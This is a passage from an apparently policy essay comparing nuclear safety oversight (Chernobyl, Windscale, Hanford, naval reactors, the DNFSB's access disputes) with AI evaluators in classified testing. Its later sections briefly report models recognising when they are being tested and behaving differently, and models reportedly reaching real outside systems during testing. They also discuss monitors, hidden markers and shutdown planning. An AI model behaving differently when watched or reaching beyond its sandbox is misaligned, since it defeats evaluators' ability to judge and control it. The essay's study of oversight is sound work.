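People often defended running the test at 200 megawatts by saying that no rule forbade it. The documents support them, and the operating procedures even told staff to reduce the reactor to 200 or 300 megawatts in some circumstances. The IAEA's advisers answered that the test program had called for much higher power, and that the staff should have stopped when they could not reach it. Both points are sound. The staff had no reason to know that low power was so dangerous, but they knew they had departed from their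 own plan.

### Appointment, records and dissent

The official account became less favorable to the designers as inquiries grew more independent of their ministry. Better computer models and looser censorship also helped, so the choice of investigators explains only part of the change. But officials knew the most important missing fact, the fault in the rods, before either of those developments. Abagyan's group had blamed the rods in May 1986, and Shcherbina had described the fault in July. Shteynberg's commission added a great deal of evidence, but its main advantage was that it could publish its findings.

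No Soviet inquiry was neutral. Meshkov and Aleksandrov had an interest in defending the reactor, the energy ministry had an interest in defending the station, and Shteynberg had worked with the people the court convicted. The IAEA printed the two 1991 reports together, so readers could see that the reports disagreed about which rules applied. Someone who read only one report could easily have missed this. In 1986, by contrast, the energy ministry's addendum had stayed inside the government.

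Access to the records depended on luck. Shteynberg's commission complained that the Soviet regulator still had no basis in law and few experts or funds of its own. When the institutes refused to give Shteynberg the records, he needed another part of the state that had them and would share them. The Supreme Court had them because it had tried the operators.

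## Giving a safety office the power to stop work

The Soviet nuclear regulator let Chernobyl's Unit 4 run for more than two years before the accident, and afterwards it could not make the reactor's designers hand over their records. In practice it lacked stop-work authority, the power to halt an operation without the consent of the people running it. Few safety officials in the secret programs had that power, but some secured changes without it, as Hanford's cuts in iodine emissions suggest. Such successes are easy to overlook because a prevented accident leads to no inquiry or trial, so studying only disasters makes safety staff seem less effective than they were.

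### Teller's committee and its successor

In 1947 the AEC appointed outside scientists and engineers to a Reactor Safeguard Committee to review the hazards of its reactors. The chairman was the physicist Edward Teller, who soon became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. Like the head of the Dugway panel, he supported the program he was reviewing. His support probably helped him, since nobody could dismiss his objections as hostility to nuclear work.

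The committee could only advise, but it had a simple rule for where to put reactors. Its 1950 formula gave the distance in miles within which nobody should live as

0.01 × √P

where P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor of 250 megawatts, like Hanford's first three, needed 5 miles. At 2,000 megawatts, roughly what those reactors reached in the 1960s, the distance would be 14 miles.

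The committee had the most influence over reactors that were still being planned. Its objection to putting a powerful test reactor near Chicago helped persuade the AEC to open a remote testing station in Idaho in 1949. It also objected to General Electric's plan for a reactor on the edge of Schenectady, New York. The company moved the project farther out and proposed enclosing the reactor in a steel sphere 225 feet across, an early version of the containment building that most Western power reactors now have.

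Hanford's reactors were already running. Like the RBMK, they used graphite to slow neutrons and water for cooling, so a loss of water could raise their power. The committee feared that a runaway reactor would spread fission products over a wide area, and it wanted to keep settlers off the Wahluke Slope, across the Columbia River from the reactors. Farmers wanted to irrigate the slope, but the AEC kept it closed for several years before opening part of it in 1953. Meanwhile, Hanford kept raising the reactors' power. The AEC more readily accepted advice that restricted farmers than advice that would have reduced plutonium output.

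In 1953 the AEC merged the committee into a new Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Three years later, the new committee told the AEC that there was too little information to show that a breeder reactor planned near Detroit could run without danger to the public. The AEC withheld the letter and approved construction that August. Members of Congress found out, and in 1957 Congress passed a law that gave the committee a permanent legal basis and made its reports on power reactor applications public. The AEC could still overrule the committee.

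### The filters and the fire at Windscale

Britain made its first plutonium in two air-cooled reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. Fans blew air through each core and up a chimney about 400 feet high. John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's atomic research establishment, heard that radioactive particles had turned up around a similar reactor at Oak Ridge and insisted on filters. Builders had already put up part of the chimneys, so the filters had to go at the top. People at the site called the filters Cockcroft's follies.

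The Oak Ridge particles seem to have come from a chemical plant rather than the reactor, so Cockcroft was right partly for the wrong reason. His rank probably mattered more than his evidence. Terence Price, a younger physicist, later recalled raising the danger of burst fuel at a meeting where others thought filters would be too difficult.

On 7 October 1957 staff began a routine heating of one of the reactors to release energy stored in its graphite, which builds up as neutrons push carbon atoms out of place. The release seemed to be dying out too early, so the operators heated the core again the next day. Their instruments did not cover its hottest parts, and by 10 October fuel was on fire. On 11 October they put the fire out with water, knowing this might cause an explosion.

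By 1957, under production pressure, Windscale was also using the reactor to make tritium for Britain's hydrogen bomb program, from cartridges containing lithium and magnesium, and managers had lengthened the interval between heatings. Either change may have contributed to the fire, though investigators never established which cartridge burned first.

The filters caught much of the radioactive dust but a smaller share of the iodine vapor. The original estimate of the iodine-131 release was 20,000 curies, and a recalculation in 2007 put it at about 49,000. Without the filters, much more cesium and other long-lived material would probably have landed on the surrounding farms.

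The site's safety staff then had a success of their own. Britain had no emergency limit for iodine in milk, so within about two days of finding the fire, they and their colleagues worked out a limit of 100,000 picocuries a liter, based on the dose to an infant's thyroid. The government banned milk from an area that grew to about 200 square miles. By Harold Knapp's estimate, milk in St. George had reached 7 to 27 times that limit in 1953, and nobody there stopped drinking it on official advice. The British ban cost money but did not reduce plutonium production, and the reactor was already wrecked.

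William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's atomic bomb, finished an inquiry within about two weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish the report. He was trying to persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear weapons information, and he feared that criticism of Britain's atomic authority would help opponents in Congress. The government instead published a shorter account, which blamed inadequate instruments and the staff's judgment. The two countries signed an information-sharing agreement in July 1958. Penney's full report did not become public until 1988.

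Britain created an independent nuclear inspectorate the next year, but the law exempted the atomic authority's own sites, including Windscale.

### The US naval reactor program

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor program from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC and was responsible for both delivering reactors and keeping them safe. His program is the best counterexample to the view that safety staff must be independent of production, although a similar combination of duties worked badly in the Soviet weapons ministry.

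Rickover's representatives at shipyards and contractors' plants reported directly to him and could hold up work. He chose officers for reactor duty himself. Examiners tested the crews, and a crew that failed could lose permission to run its reactor until it retrained. Rickover stayed in charge for three decades, so he could expect to still be there when any defect he had accepted came to light. His successors serve eight-year terms.

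The American program reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years. The Soviet navy had several, including a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 that killed eight men within weeks and an explosion during refueling near Vladivostok in 1985 that killed ten. Different designs and hurried Soviet construction may explain part of the difference. Most of the evidence for the American record also comes from the program itself, although Congress's investigators reviewed its laboratories and training reactors in 1991 and found no significant problems.

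Rickover's caution could also be dangerous. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after flooding led to a reactor shutdown. His procedure for restarting the reactor was slow, which may have left the crew without the power they needed to reach the surface. His office later shortened the procedure.

The Navy had a stronger reason for caution than managers of a plutonium plant did. Its crews lived a few yards from the reactor, and an accident could destroy the ship the program existed to power. At Hanford, a manager could increase plutonium output while the people downwind took much of the risk.

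### Dividing the Atomic Energy Commission

By the early 1970s the AEC was both promoting and licensing civilian power reactors. Some of its staff doubted that emergency cooling water would reach a reactor's core after a large pipe broke. Another AEC division controlled the research that could settle the question, but its director gave priority to developing a breeder reactor. The regulators therefore depended on a promoter of nuclear power for the data they needed to challenge the industry.

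Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and in January 1975 two agencies took over its work. One of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licensed civilian reactors and could order them to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and the station stayed closed for two years.

The AEC's weapons plants went to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy, which both ran them and regulated their nuclear safety. Splitting the AEC therefore ended the conflict of interest at power stations but not at Hanford and the other weapons sites.

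### The Soviet regulator in 1986

In July 1986 Boris Shcherbina complained to the Soviet Politburo that the leaders of the nuclear regulator, created in 1983 out of the weapons ministry, took a narrow view of their duties. The regulator inspected only the nuclear parts of a power station. A second inspectorate covered pressurized pipes and lifting equipment, and the energy ministry inspected its own turbines and generators. The test at Chernobyl's Unit 4 involved the reactor, the cooling pumps and a turbine, so no single inspectorate was responsible for all of it.

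The IAEA's advisers wrote that resisting production pressure requires a strong, independent regulator with enough resources, government support and enforcement powers. They found that the Soviet Union lacked one. Its regulator was weak at analyzing designs as well as enforcing rules, so the power to close reactors would have been of limited use. Inspectors could not have justified closing a station because of its control rods without first understanding them.

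After the accident, the government required an inspector to be present when a station brought a reactor back to full operation. The Politburo dismissed the regulator's head, Evgeny Kulov. Yuri Laushkin, the regulator's inspector at Chernobyl, was one of the six men convicted in 1987. He received two years for failing to use an authority that his own agency had interpreted narrowly.

### The US board for weapons plants

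Chernobyl also drew attention to the American weapons plants. The Department of Energy shut Hanford's N Reactor, which used graphite and water, in January 1987, and by the end of August 1988 none of the department's production reactors was running. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) that September. In the presentation *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Energy Department official Sosson (2026) attributes Congress's decision to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

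The board advises the Secretary of Energy, who remains both operator and regulator of the plants. It cannot fine a contractor or close a building. Congress could have put the plants under the NRC instead, but weapons production would then have depended on another agency's permission.

The board's main power is to make formal public recommendations. The secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond to it, and if the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the matter goes to the president. The board can also demand reports. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium facilities at Savannah River, in South Carolina, the board required yearly reports on safety improvements there.

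Persuasion has sometimes been enough to stop work. In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos halted work in the laboratory's main plutonium building because of weak controls against accidental chain reactions. The board's staff had been reporting such problems, but so had others, so the board deserves only part of the credit.

### The access dispute of 2018

The law requires the secretary to give the board prompt access to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary" for its work. The secretary may deny someone access only if they lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties.

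In 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which let its own officials decide what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needed to see and withhold drafts and internal deliberations. According to the board's April 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB 2026), Congress responded by narrowing the grounds on which an energy secretary could refuse the board information and confirming that the board could see deliberative information as long as it did not publish it. The department replaced the order, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on access.

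The same defense law for fiscal year 2020 also weakened the board. It stopped most members from serving after their terms ended, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Without timely appointments, the board would now shrink.

### One member and eight refusals

The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members, one short of a quorum, according to DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers finished his second term on 18 October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in August 2026, according to a campaigners' appeal reposted in nuclear-news'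 *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only nonbinding advice. The board's formal recommendations were never binding either, but the secretary had to respond to them. Exchange Monitor reported that before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports. Some department officials have since cited the lack of a quorum to explain why requests went unanswered. The board replies that the department must cooperate whether or not the board has a quorum.

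Access got worse after the board lost its quorum, though not immediately. DNFSB (2025) told Congress it had no refusals to report for the first half of 2025. For the second half, DNFSB (2026) reported delays but no formal refusals. In its report of 10 July 2026, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

Several of them followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026 from Greg Sosson and another senior Energy Department official. The officials told field offices not to share drafts or internal deliberations with the board. Staff who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. The officials argued that the board has no jurisdiction over nonnuclear buildings or the safety of atomic weapons, and that the secretary has to protect the confidentiality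 of executive decisions.

The department has a reasonable case about jurisdiction, since the law limits the board to defense nuclear facilities. Its position on drafts is much weaker, because Congress settled that question after 2018. On weapons, the memorandum omits the next sentence of the law, which gives the board access to any information on atomic weapons it needs for its work. When the department blacks out material it considers outside the board's jurisdiction, the board cannot check whether the department is right.

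The board lost access to a regular safety call between headquarters and the weapons sites, and to planning meetings for underground plutonium experiments in Nevada that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The department also paused its help with a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a weapon containing explosives. The board could not complete the review.

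In April 2026, staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) met a department lawyer in Nevada about what the board's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) calls a recent trend of refusals. The dispute was still unresolved that November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board could not get unredacted reports, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous work in Nevada.

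In July 2026, the board stopped publishing its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it and the department worked out how to review documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The suspension may be temporary, but an advisory board gets much of its influence from publicity.

### Changes to the department's safety rules

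The board lost access while the department was increasing weapons production and rewriting its safety rules. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons plants within the department, set up a team to speed up production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The team was to consider reducing requirements for the safety basis, the analysis of hazards and controls that supports a facility's permission to operate. The team was also to reconsider the controls against accidental chain reactions. The board asked for the team's draft plan by October 2025 and still did not have it in July 2026.

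The board also could not get a memorandum from the secretary about removing ALARA from all the department's directives and regulations. ALARA means keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are below the legal limit. Like the AEC's 1948 goal for stack gas, it keeps managers from stopping at a numerical limit. Critics think it leads to expensive reductions in doses that may do no harm. The memorandum's title indicates approval of the change, but the department was still revising its worker radiation rule in the first half of 2026.

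In May 2026 the department added expiry provisions to several of its regulations. It had also approved permanent exemptions from safety basis requirements for two projects at Pantex, and in June it refused to give the board the technical reviews behind them. The exemptions may be sound, but the outside experts on the board's staff cannot judge them without the reviews.

The largest change came on 13 August 2026, when the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its laboratories and production plants and canceled four others. The department described this as a move from checking procedures to holding contractors accountable for results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators objected that the changes removed standardized reporting of incidents and injuries, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Their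 objection is serious because the department needs comparable incident reports to judge its contractors' results. The letter does not establish that any plant has become more dangerous.

### Whistleblowers and the Hanford waste plant

A worker who cannot get a hazard corrected may report it to an outsider. Congress extended the nuclear industry's whistleblower law to most of the department's contractors in 1992, but left out those working on naval reactors. A worker with a security clearance can share secret information only with people entitled to hear it, such as an inspector general, certain congressional committees or the board's staff. The worker also needs to keep the clearance. Officials may not revoke it in retaliation, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally refused to judge whether a revocation was justified.

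Walter Tamosaitis led research for URS, a subcontractor on a plant to turn Hanford's liquid waste into glass. In 2010 he warned that heavy particles might settle in the plant's mixing tanks, which could trap hydrogen or collect enough plutonium for a chain reaction. The main contractor, Bechtel, could earn several million dollars for closing the mixing question by 30 June. Tamosaitis presented a list of unresolved problems at the start of July, and URS removed him from the project the next day. The companies said his work there was ending anyway. He spent the following months in a basement office with little to do.

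He took his case to the board, which investigated and in June 2011 recommended that the department correct a flawed safety culture at the plant. In 2012 the department stopped work on parts of the plant because of technical problems, including problems with mixing. URS laid Tamosaitis off in 2013. An appeals court ruled the next year that he could have a jury trial, and in 2015 the company settled for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

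Tamosaitis's technical warning succeeded about three years before he received any compensation, and he never got his post back. Unlike a weapons designer, he could speak to reporters, and a jury could have heard his case, because most of the evidence about the waste plant was unclassified.

The DNFSB still accepts safety complaints from the department's employees and contractors. After workers at Pantex questioned the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly, the board investigated and in October 2025 identified 19 possible improvements. The department missed the April 2026 deadline to respond.

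### Five questions about a safety post

These cases suggest five questions for judging whether a safety official can act on a warning. The table applies them to Hanford's Health Instruments staff, Mayak's dosimetrists, the Soviet regulator and the American board.

| Question | Hanford, 1949 | Mayak, 1957 | Soviet regulator, 1986 | US board, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays? | General Electric, which ran the plant | Apparently the plant's management | The Soviet government; the office grew out of the weapons ministry | President and Senate appoint; Congress funds; four of five seats were empty in August |
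| What may it see? | The plant, its emissions and the surrounding land | Radiation levels inside and outside the plant | The nuclear parts of a power station | By law, whatever it needs for its work; in practice, less |
| Whom may it tell? | Managers and the AEC, but not residents | Managers and the ministry, but not villagers | The government | The secretary, Congress and the public, with routine reports suspended in July |
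| Can it halt work? | It could delay dissolving fuel in bad weather | No known power to do so | Not effectively | No |
| Who reviews a refusal? | Plant managers, then the AEC | The ministry responsible for plutonium | The government that set electricity targets | The secretary; Congress can intervene |

Hanford's staff had more power to stop work than the board that oversees today's weapons plants, although a company employed them. They could delay a routine operation for a few hours because managers had agreed to the weather rules beforehand, but this did not let them veto the Green Run. A department rule similarly gives individual workers at today's plants the right to stop work when they find a serious danger, a right the board lacks.

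The board's appointments are formally the most independent of the four. But a president who wants less oversight can leave seats empty, and vacancies weaken the board whatever their cause. Mayak's dosimetrists, by contrast, could report their readings only to the plant's director and a ministry that wanted the plant to keep running.

Rickover would do badly on the last question because almost nobody could overrule him. Cockcroft had no formal power to close Windscale. But both could decide how engineers built a reactor, so they could build safety measures into the equipment before any operator had to choose between safety and output. Cockcroft's filters were still at the top of the Windscale chimney in 1957, when the fuel was burning and nobody on shift knew.

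## What carries over to evaluators in classified AI projects

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They are the nearest present-day counterparts of Hanford's monitors and Mayak's dosimetrists. Some use classified information, and many work for the companies whose models they test.

### Who tests models with classified information

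The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main civilian tester in the United States. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

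CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that his successor left after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily. In the autumn the government renamed the center CAISSI, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

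The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, now has a larger formal role in testing. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

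The National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear weapons knowledge in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter the two had built to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The filter was about 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs without revealing the weapons secrets behind it.

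The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has six to eight times CAISI's budget, depending on the account. The White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies have tested them, according to a Politico report summarized in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

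The developers have promised outside checks as well. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. However, the companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

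### Military use and the question of a secret project

In June 2026 Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires testing and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. Agencies are generally expected to adapt commercial or open-source models, but may develop their own when no commercial product is suitable. A classified annex was due by early September.

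No public document establishes a secret government project to build the most advanced models. The closest official program is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission is public and is meant mainly to use AI for scientific research at the national laboratories. NSPM-11 extends it to national security work. The annex could authorize something larger, but outsiders cannot know. For now, the nuclear comparison applies mainly to secret testing and use of models that private companies have built.

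### Who has compared AI with the bomb project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take a leading role in AI development by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should, because companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He also argued that a secure lead would leave time for safety work. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as people at most intellectual work.

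Hanford gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument about time, since the plant cut its iodine releases while the United States had no nuclear rival. But a lead relieves pressure only if officials believe they have one, and they can misjudge its length, as the CIA did before the first Soviet bomb test.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed a secret AI race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because rivals would notice a project that large and might sabotage it. They preferred a comparison with nuclear deterrence. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, at the research group Forethought, tentatively opposed merging Western AI projects into one, mainly because it would concentrate power.

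Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor depart furthest from the nuclear parallel. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that restricting it to a few trusted organizations would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile. If they are right, the safety of AI depends more on the many places where people use it than on the laboratory, and evaluators inside one secret project could control only a small part of the risk.

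The nuclear cases are more useful for judging what would happen to the safety staff than for deciding who should build AI and how secretly, the subject of most of this debate.

### Haste, secrecy and the employer

Rivalry is a reason for haste in both settings. NSPM-11 called for a "decisive and enduring" advantage and gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could adopt new models quickly. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from governance first to speed first. Trump had also called off signing an earlier testing order because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. These policies create production pressure, but there is no public evidence that an evaluator has cut short a test to meet a deadline.

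Compartmentation is easier to justify in AI testing than it was for many radiation readings. A dose limit works just as well when everyone knows it, but developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its score meaningless. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the results or for keeping a developer's own safety staff from learning why the government considers a model dangerous.

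Many evaluators also depend on the developer for their jobs, as Hanford's monitors depended on Du Pont and General Electric. The accord asks each company to assign an internal team to check its controls and make sure problems are fixed. AI researchers can at least find work elsewhere more easily than a Mayak dosimetrist could. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI's developers believe it could kill everyone. Someone with a security clearance could also resign, but could not reveal the classified results that prompted the decision.

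Government evaluators may face pressure from their own employer, the government. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the center's findings, while others think that closer contact with the president could bring the center more influence and money. General Groves's choice of his own medical chief raised a similar problem, since access to the person in charge can help a safety official be heard but also make the official easier to control.

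### Setting limits and estimating harm without a common unit

A health physicist could measure a dose in rem and compare it with a limit, but AI evaluators have no equivalent unit. They usually use benchmarks, which are standardized sets of questions or tasks, and they are still inventing them for some of the most serious dangers.

In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported results for roughly 30 models. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Even when the models classified a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it.

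Such a score is hard to turn into an estimate of harm. Harold Knapp could at least measure most of the steps between fallout and a thyroid dose. To do the same for DualChem, an evaluator would need to know how much a correct answer helps a novice, how many people would misuse it, and how often they would fail at some later step. Researchers can study the first in controlled trials, but the others depend heavily on guesses about people's intentions and skills.

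The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a very capable system. He cites the calculations physicists made before the first atomic test to check whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists had equations for the nuclear reactions that worried them. There is no comparable theory for predicting when people will lose control of an AI system, so the estimate would depend mostly on the assumptions behind it. Writing those assumptions down could still be useful, because critics could then challenge them.

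NSA officials face a narrower task because, under the executive order, they are to set a threshold only for cyber abilities. The order does not define that threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials could also agree on a unit of measurement and still overlook a danger. The AEC had a unit for fallout, but its guideline did not account for the iodine in milk. Kapoor describes a similar weakness in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

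### Testing software that can respond to the test

Unlike reactor staff, evaluators can copy a model, change it and repeat a dangerous test thousands of times, as long as the model cannot reach outside systems. This isolation matters because models have reportedly targeted real systems during testing, including an Australian government website.

Even thousands of tests can miss a rare failure. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is

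(1 − p)^n

After n runs without a failure, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such runs, the rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Iodine-131 decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model's output can change when its instructions or surroundings resemble a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to rate how likely each transcript was to have come from a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model would give the test transcript the higher rating about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

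A model may recognize a test without behaving better during it. In 2025, Anthropic examined this by suppressing patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing tests, and some kinds of misbehavior became more common. So evaluators can alter a model to check whether recognizing a test improves its behavior, a problem that radiation never posed. But they need access to the model's internal workings, which neither the executive order nor the accord guarantees.

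### Informing the public

AI companies publish much more about their products' dangers than the AEC did about its plants. They issue long reports with new models and have disclosed cyberattacks that involved their own models. But they can choose what to leave out. Under the government's testing framework, neither the companies nor the administration has to release the results or even confirm that a company took part.

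In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. The pause was still in effect in November, although CAISI had published safety guidance with other agencies in the meantime. None of these reports identifies a dangerous finding that officials suppressed, so the evidence of suppression is much weaker than in the Utah sheep case.

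The testing framework is also secret. Officials finished it by early August but did not publish it, and later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to withhold the test questions and details of models' weaknesses. It is harder to see how publishing the rules for choosing models, or a list of participating companies, would help an attacker.

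Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on some of their 2026 models credit Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but mention none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings privately.

### Advice, accidents and defects

The 30-day testing period gives evaluators a chance to object before a company releases a powerful model, just as Herbert Parker's staff could have objected before the Green Run. But the period begins only when the developer is close to sharing the model with outsiders, and an accident can happen earlier, during training or testing.

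On 16 October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for that earlier stage, which NSA (2026) announced as advice on preparing for and managing incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise developers to give AI agents access only to the systems they need, to place hidden markers that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not, and to test the monitoring before relying on it. They also advise developers to plan how to shut agents down, including when the monitoring fails. The instruments on Mayak's waste tanks failed, which is a reason to plan for monitoring failures.

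The agencies advise keeping the model and its test environment after an incident to the extent that investigators need them. Being able to rerun a saved model could make the cause much easier to find than it was at Chernobyl, where nobody could rerun Unit 4. But the developer would still hold the evidence, and sharing AI-specific details with the government is voluntary. An outside investigator might need a court to get that evidence, as Nikolai Shteynberg did to get the reactor's records.

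The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as promising independent assessments of whether their controls "are operating as intended." An auditor who followed the accord's wording literally could approve a badly designed control because it worked as its designers meant it to. The RBMK reactor's emergency rods, for example, moved exactly as designed, but the design was flawed.

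NSPM-11 could make it harder to correct defects in models that the military uses. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable such a model, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier should not be able to switch off a system that soldiers depend on during a battle, but this rule also means that a company whose evaluators found a serious fault might have to persuade the agency using the model before fixing or withdrawing it. NSPM-11 does not set out an emergency procedure for this. The contracts might, but they are not public.

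### Stopping work and the five questions

The October guidance advises developers to start or resume training runs, tests and releases only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Those leaders are usually also responsible for releasing products on time. A company could give its safety staff a veto as well, but the guidance does not require one.

The US government can block access to an AI model, but its evaluators do not hold that power. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

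The table applies the five questions about a safety post to the testing framework under Executive Order 14409.

| Question | What public documents show | What they leave unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays? | The NSA's director, a presidential appointee, decides which models count; agencies use existing funds | Who carries out the tests, and who can remove them |
| What may it see? | Models that developers choose to submit, for up to 30 days before release to partners | Whether evaluators see training records, models without safeguards or models used only inside the company |
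| Whom may it tell? | Developers, "as appropriate", and other agencies involved | Whether evaluators may take a disputed result to Congress or the public |
| Can it halt work? | No; the order does not authorize mandatory licensing | When officials would use other powers, such as export controls |
| Who reviews a refusal? | No reviewer appears in the order | Whether the unpublished framework names one |

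The NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that, as a result, nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centers that already do secret government work as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. The candidates include the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Knapp worked after the AEC.

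These centers would not depend on AI companies for money, and many of their staff already have clearances. But they would still depend on the government, especially the Defense Department, which wants the models quickly. The proposal would therefore do more to catch technical errors than to protect an assessor whose findings displeased the department. It would also take time, though a second opinion on the test methods need not delay each model.

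### Whistleblowers with security clearances

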